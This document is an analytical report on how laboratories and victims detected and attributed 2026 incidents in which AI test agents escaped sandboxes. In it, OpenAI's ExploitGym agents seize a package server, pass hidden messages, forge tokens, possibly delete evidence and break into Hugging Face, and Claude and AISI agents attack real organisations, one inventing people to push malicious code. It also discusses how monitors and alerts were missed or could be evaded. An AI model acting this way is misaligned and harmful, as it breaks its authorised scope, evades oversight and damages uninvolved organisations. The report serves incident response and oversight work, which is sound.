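On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The responders had correctly established that the activity came from a test, and a port sweep can be a normal part of a hacking evaluation. But the package server was there to supply software, and nobody had authorised the agents to use it for messages or to move around the network, so the correct verdict was out-of-bounds test activity.

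The responders also seem to have missed that, on the evening of 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the package server and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone found this during the first investigation. Checking the server's list of administrators might have revealed it.

OpenAI does not explain the decision to let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have thought that an agent in a hacking evaluation was allowed to do all this, or they may have recognised that it wasn't but trusted the sandbox to contain the damage. A written scope would help with the first mistake but not the second.

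### 5 July: OpenAI repairs the server and resumes testing

The agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, after another alert, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that could run commands on the server. By then the agents had held administrator access for almost nine days.

This time the responders recognised a serious compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, with the known routes to administrator access blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

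The responders had repaired the server but hadn't dealt with the agents' reasons for attacking it. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, so it was likely to look for another way out after the repair closed the first one.

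Rebuilding the server also couldn't undo what a model had learned in training. While the message board and the route to the internet were available, OpenAI had trained the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Agents running on that model soon found a new way to leave messages, putting them in folder names instead of files.

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, which may have been an earlier warning. The company doesn't say who made them. If research agents did, some were still looking for a way out before the cyber evaluations restarted.

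### 19 July: more than five hours from alert to halt

OpenAI reports no alert from its own tools during the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The monitoring tool raised the third alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, for unusual requests involving identities and permissions on the package server. According to OpenAI's timeline, a lot had happened before responders began stopping the runs.

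| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine underneath the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:11 | Someone deletes containers and storage volumes that agents had created |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
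| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

Responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. They eventually linked the alert to ExploitGym and correctly treated the activity as an incident, but at first they didn't know that the agents had also attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says it had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face on 19 July and found one the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

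The deletions at 17:11 may have destroyed evidence. OpenAI doesn't say who made them, but it was most likely the agents, because the deletions came 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began to act.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Someone with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried, but California's lawsuit cites an October disclosure by the company that agents it used internally could suppress alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

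During the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the internal research model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### Why the alerts were hard to trace and act on

Many research workloads used the same credential for the package server, which made it hard to tell one run from another. The credential also let agents write files to the server, so they could start the first message board without breaking in. Their notes probably looked much like other traffic from authorised users.

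A shared credential also makes it difficult to stop only one run, because revoking the credential cuts off every other workload that uses it. This may have made stopping part of the activity on 27 June look more disruptive, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

After the July compromise, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. But agents could still use parts of the rebuilt server anonymously, and anonymous access is no better than a shared credential for identifying which run made a request. The server should also have refused requests without a credential.

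**Different teams knew different things.** The internal team that saw the message board in May knew that agents had reached the internet. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board and the movement through the network. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

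Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the message board as unknown to OpenAI employees, but the technical report, published eight days later, describes employees seeing it in May and June. It seems some people knew about the board, but those who decided how to respond in July did not.

OpenAI's explanation, which is believable, is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A researcher who sees agents passing notes may regard it as a strange training result, while a security engineer may regard a port sweep from a hacking evaluation as expected. Each explanation seems adequate until the two compare what they know. If the May team had filed a report that the June responders could find, the responders would have known that agents using this server had already escaped to the internet.

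New agents used **material left over from earlier runs** to gain access. On 13 July, agents stole the key the package server used to sign its access tokens, the digital passes it accepts from users. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found stored key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used these to make themselves a new administrator credential.

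These agents ran on a different internal model from the two that broke into Hugging Face. An investigator who traced the forged credential to the original theft could therefore have blamed the wrong run and the wrong model. Stopping the original agents wouldn't have helped, because any agent that found the key material could use it.

The agents also didn't need to leave a program running on the server, because they could make another credential at any time. A search for malicious programs could have found nothing while the agents still had access. To remove that access, responders had to replace the signing key as well as delete the accounts.

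### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI is expanding its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems examine a model's tool use and the reasoning it writes before it acts. It had mainly monitored its internal coding agents this way, not its research workloads. KPBS reports that, after the break-in, OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

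Fortune reports that OpenAI says it had always closely monitored its "highest risk workloads". If that is true, either OpenAI did not count hacking evaluations without safety filters as highest-risk, or its monitoring failed to catch months of messages between agents.

Under the new arrangements, the monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

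In August, OpenAI was still working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page. It was also developing tools to halt evaluations by type, which would let responders stop every ExploitGym run without first working out which one had caused the alert.

The company also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who approves a restart would have been especially useful in July, because that person could have asked why the agents had attacked the package server as well as whether it was working again. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July.

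The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A smaller laboratory may be unable to monitor every evaluation this way, but could start with those that run without safety filters.

### Would the 30-minute rule have stopped the June run?

The rule might not have applied to the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of chain-of-thought monitoring and the alert came from a cybersecurity tool. A port sweep inside the research environment also might not have counted as severe enough to page anyone.

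However, the responders' findings should have been severe enough to escalate. By the end of their investigation, they had evidence of attempts to get around boundaries and of unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which are on OpenAI's planned list of reasons to escalate an alert. The new arrangements would therefore work better if responders had to reassess an alert's severity after learning its cause.

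Even then, the outcome would depend on how responders define "false positive". The June alert correctly reported a port sweep. If a false positive is any alert not caused by an outside intruder, responders could clear this one by tracing it to ExploitGym, and the run would continue as it did in June. If responders have to show that the agents stayed within their permissions, they couldn't clear it, because the responders knew about the message board.

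OpenAI's report doesn't define the term, so responders could read it either way.

A pause on 27 June would have come after the agents obtained administrator access but before they first ran commands through scripts on the server, which OpenAI's timeline dates to 29 June. It would probably also have prevented the outage on 4 July. It is less certain that it would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July and the agents escaped again soon after the evaluations resumed.

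The rule would have made a clearer difference on 19 July. If responders had received the alert at 12:03 and paused the runs half an hour later, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. If the notification had taken another half-hour to arrive, they would still have paused the runs by 13:03. But OpenAI says only that it "later" connected the alert to ExploitGym. If that took more than an hour, responders would have had to pause a much wider group of workloads to meet the deadline.

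Thirty minutes can also be too long. On 11 July, agents first got Hugging Face's internal configuration data at 04:38, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted working credentials on their message board for other agents to use. To prevent this, a pause would have had to come before the investigation.

### OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight, about a system it expanded after the break-in.

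OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. It doesn't say how often the same monitors would have paged staff about harmless activity. That rate matters because people who receive many false alarms may start clearing alerts quickly, especially when they have only half an hour to decide.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, said the AI agents that helped METR analyse the July transcripts often missed key details or were wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's monitoring plan. The comparison is imperfect because Greenblatt's team needed to reconstruct how hundreds of agents worked together, while a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong and call a person. The July agents often stated their intentions openly, which made problems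 easier to notice.

A monitoring tool had already alerted responders two weeks before the breach, and they had found the message board. OpenAI's claim about a page more than a day before the breach may well be true, but the page would have helped only if the people who received it had reached a different conclusion than those responders had.

### What outsiders have and haven't checked

METR's investigation doesn't settle whether OpenAI's responders acted reasonably. The agreed period for the investigation ran from 26 June to 13 July, which includes the first two alerts, but almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR also states that the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies were out of scope.

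METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't set out to confirm its claims, so METR provides no independent check on the June verdict, the 19 July response or the claim about earlier paging. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but doesn't list which findings they checked.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI's own account supports the charge that it missed signs, but to show that it ignored them, the state would need evidence of what the May team and the June responders understood at the time.

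The complaint and the technical report also differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then told Hugging Face about the likely connection.

The three alerts probably cover only a small part of what went wrong. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, the same month as the port sweep. OpenAI reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but that is the company's own count and not a count of confirmed attacks. Nobody has published how many of them raised an alert, or how many alerts responders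 closed because the activity came from a test.

The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November. If the case proceeds, the state may obtain records showing why the on-call staff let the June run continue.

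## How can an outside organisation learn that an intrusion came from someone else's AI test?

An outside organisation usually learns that an intrusion came from an AI test because the laboratory tells it. The organisation did not authorise the test or receive notice of it, and it has no control team to ask or test record to search, so it has to treat the test agent as an intruder. In the best-documented cases of 2026, outsiders sometimes noticed the activity, but none identified the tester without the tester's help.

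### Hugging Face investigates an unknown attacker

Hugging Face has given the fullest account by a victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses language models to sort its security signals and detected the July break-in by correlating several of those signals. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, puts the detection "earlier this week". By then, OpenAI's agents had probably had access for about two days. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the agents' early reconnaissance as low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate.

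Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could do all of this without knowing who the attacker was.

Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

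Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, and they often fail to distinguish authorised testers too. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

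The agents launched the attack from a sandbox they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Some of the best evidence came from this sandbox, outside Hugging Face's network, where Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which matches those logs with Hugging Face's own logs and covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Other victims may not be able to get an attacker's logs.

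Even with this evidence, Hugging Face couldn't name the source on 16 July. It described an autonomous agent system that appeared to use software built for security research. It didn't know which model the attacker was using, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It didn't mention the possibility that a laboratory was testing its own model.

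Some clues pointed to a test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. A criminal with so much access would probably have looked for something more valuable. SANS also says the agents' monologues and benchmark code cluttered the evidence, and that some of the code resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. This material may have been the best clue to the attack's origin, though responders had good reason to treat it as noise.

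A benchmark's name still doesn't show who is running it. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's evaluation, so they might not have been able to help. A criminal could also plant benchmark code to make an attack look like a test.

### How the companies made the link on 20 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. The companies were in touch three days before they discovered the connection between the break-in and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone there considered that its agents might be responsible, although its responders had investigated two alerts about test agents in the previous three weeks.

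OpenAI found the connection while cleaning up after its alert of 19 July. Its responders were examining files from an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had used this account to store stolen material and attack tools. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI then realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also recounts this, from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face reported two further matches from its investigation: the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

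Each match could have had another explanation:

- **The credentials** might have been stolen twice, or a second intruder might have found them where the first had left them.
- **The hostname** might have appeared because an outsider had broken into OpenAI's server and was attacking from there.
- **The storage account** had a password that was already public, so several intruders could have used it.

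Together, the three matches are hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were involved, but they don't show that the agents carried out every action in Hugging Face's log. To establish that, the companies would have to match individual actions, as a control team does with a test record.

Credentials are especially useful for this kind of comparison. Two long random access tokens are extremely unlikely to match by chance, and once the owner has revoked a token, the companies can discuss it openly. If some tokens might still work, the companies could compare fingerprints instead. They would agree on a random value, *r*, and each would compute this for every token it held:

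**fingerprint = SHA-256(*r*, token)**

One proposal is for the two companies to compare fingerprints of the tokens they hold, computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Matching fingerprints show that both companies hold the same token, and neither has to reveal tokens the other lacks. This wouldn't be safe for short passwords, because the other company could guess them and compute their fingerprints. A match is also weak evidence that the intrusion came from the test if the token was already public. For example, OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too.

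OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source on 21 July, nine days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data and four days after the public disclosure. If OpenAI's monitoring tool hadn't raised the alert on 19 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn the source.

Other organisations also had to rely on OpenAI to notify them. On 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. The account holders might then have to hear about it from the services.

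### Who noticed the other intrusions?

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

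In the most serious case, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

In the remaining case, the victim was several steps removed from the test. Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude hadn't known the company existed, so a list of the test's intended targets wouldn't have included it.

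Anthropic sent notifications to the three organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account three days later. Anthropic also gave PyPI indicators of the attack, but doesn't mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems that had run the package.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own agents' activity much sooner. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and on 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's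 GPT-5.6 Sol.

One agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and invented people to press for its approval. A maintainer rejected the code. Someone outside AISI also suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Both protected themselves without needing to know that a government test agent was responsible. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with.

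| Case | Who noticed the activity | How the source became known | Time from access to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It compared evidence with OpenAI | 9 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic searched its test transcripts | At least 88 days for the earliest incident |
| AISI and GitHub | AISI, and a maintainer who refused the code | AISI reviewed its runs | 10 days at most |

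The 88 days run from the end of April because Anthropic says only that the earliest activity happened that month. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and AISI had notified GitHub by 4 August, when it published its report.

The Australian government was also told late. OpenAI's models reportedly accessed government websites on 18 June, including the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later and more than seven weeks after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face.

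Irregular found another case, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the companies hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular has also run tests with Meta and Google, so a victim who traced an attack to Irregular would still have to ask whose model was responsible.

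These cases suggest that how long a victim waits to be notified depends mainly on when the tester examines its own activity. But they include only intrusions that somebody found and disclosed, so they can't show how many victims are still unaware.

Outsiders also have little opportunity to check whether a laboratory has found everything. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic in September that it hadn't released the logs he had requested or answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

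### Which remedies would help the victim?

**Promptly searching a laboratory's own logs** has been the most successful remedy so far. Anthropic found its first three incidents within about a day of starting to look, and could have found the earliest ones months sooner if it had searched routinely. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests. It has since added a classifier that can block an attempted escape, end the run and alert a person.

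A search can also miss an incident. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first review had left out. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the batch contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. SecurityWeek says, more cautiously, that it found no further cases "of comparable or greater severity".

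When a victim publicly discloses an unexplained attack by AI agents, laboratories should immediately search the network logs of their test environments for the victim's domain. Researchers download models from Hugging Face all the time, so searching all company traffic for its domain would produce many harmless matches, but a sandbox that shouldn't have internet access ought to produce none. This is a proposal, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention making such a search after 16 July.

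**Shared indicators** would give the laboratory more to search for. Hugging Face's disclosure didn't list any source addresses, hostnames or file hashes. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and included it, someone at OpenAI might have recognised it before 20 July.

But Hugging Face would have had reasons to keep the hostname private. Attackers can learn from published indicators what the defenders have found, and OpenAI might have been another victim. A private exchange avoids both problems. Companies already share indicators privately after attacks, as Anthropic did with PyPI, but a standing exchange where laboratories and victims share indicators from test agents is still a proposal. Any exchange would have to be quick, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face used short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their control channels.

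**A contact point staffed at all hours** would give victims somewhere to ask. Under this proposal, each laboratory and outside evaluator would publish a phone number answered by someone who can search the test records and stop a run. Parts of this already exist. Hugging Face publishes a security email address, and OpenAI's new monitoring can page staff at any hour, though OpenAI describes those pages as responses to its own monitors, not to calls from outsiders.

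The caller should give the times in UTC, the source and target addresses, and any hostnames or token fingerprints. The laboratory should then say what it has searched as well as what it found. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's agents were involved, OpenAI might have wrongly answered no in good faith, and Hugging Face might then have ruled it out as a source. "We have searched these runs and found nothing yet" would be more accurate and leave the question open.

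Laboratories also need a reliable way to contact victims. Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and sent notices on Monday, but one organisation still hadn't responded by Thursday. A company may reasonably suspect a scam if a stranger writes that their AI has broken into its servers. A national cybersecurity agency could confirm that the notice is genuine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already runs a free Early Warning service, which AISI recommends joining, but delivering notices about AI tests would be a new role for it.

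**Published address ranges** exist for research that scans the internet, and laboratories could publish similar lists for test agents. Such lists would have been little help to Hugging Face or GitHub, because the agents sent traffic through other services, but they might help when an agent attacks directly from an evaluator's machine. A laboratory that believes a sandbox has no internet access has no reason to publish an address for it, so to cover that case it would have to list the addresses of its entire research network. A company should use such a list only to decide whom to call, and never let traffic through because its address is listed.

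**Signed agent identities** have a similar weakness. Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and an escaped agent can avoid the system that adds its signature. The agent on GitHub was already inventing human identities, and signing its requests would have undermined them. Signatures are more useful for recognising agents that stay within their controls.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to block internet access by default, state the scope in every prompt and monitor runs as they happen, among other practices. These could prevent many intrusions or stop them early. The published practices don't cover who should notify an outside victim or how quickly. OpenAI is writing a white paper with Irregular on containing models during tests.

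### What changes once the victim knows it was a test?

A laboratory's confirmation gives the victim useful information but doesn't make the access authorised, since only Hugging Face could permit an attack on its servers. Accepting an apology doesn't authorise the access retroactively, although the victim may decide not to take legal action.

Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988 after a student released it as an experiment. Courts upheld the student's conviction because he had intended to access computers without authorisation, even if he hadn't intended the damage. Prosecutors may find intent harder to prove against OpenAI, because nobody there appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. That would make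 a conviction less likely, but it wouldn't mean the agents had permission.

The victim also has to continue its response, because other people may use what the agents took or left behind. OpenAI's agents posted live Hugging Face credentials on their message board and put some private data in public repositories, encrypting at least part of it. Hugging Face would have had to replace those credentials even if OpenAI had notified it within an hour. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused.

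Knowing the source helps the victim decide what to investigate next. The victim can ask the laboratory for transcripts and network logs, a list of the data its agents copied, and confirmation that every related run has stopped. The laboratory should keep the evidence until the victim agrees that it can be deleted, and restrict access to any stolen data in the meantime. Because the agents were looking for benchmark answers, the data is less likely to be sold, but the victim still has to find out whether anyone else copied it from a public repository.

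The victim should compare the laboratory's records with its own logs before attributing an action to the test. It should keep the case open for any action it can't match to those records, and tell its customers and the authorities what it has established so far. If it has already reported a criminal attack, it can add that a laboratory has accepted responsibility for some of the activity, without withdrawing its report of unauthorised access.
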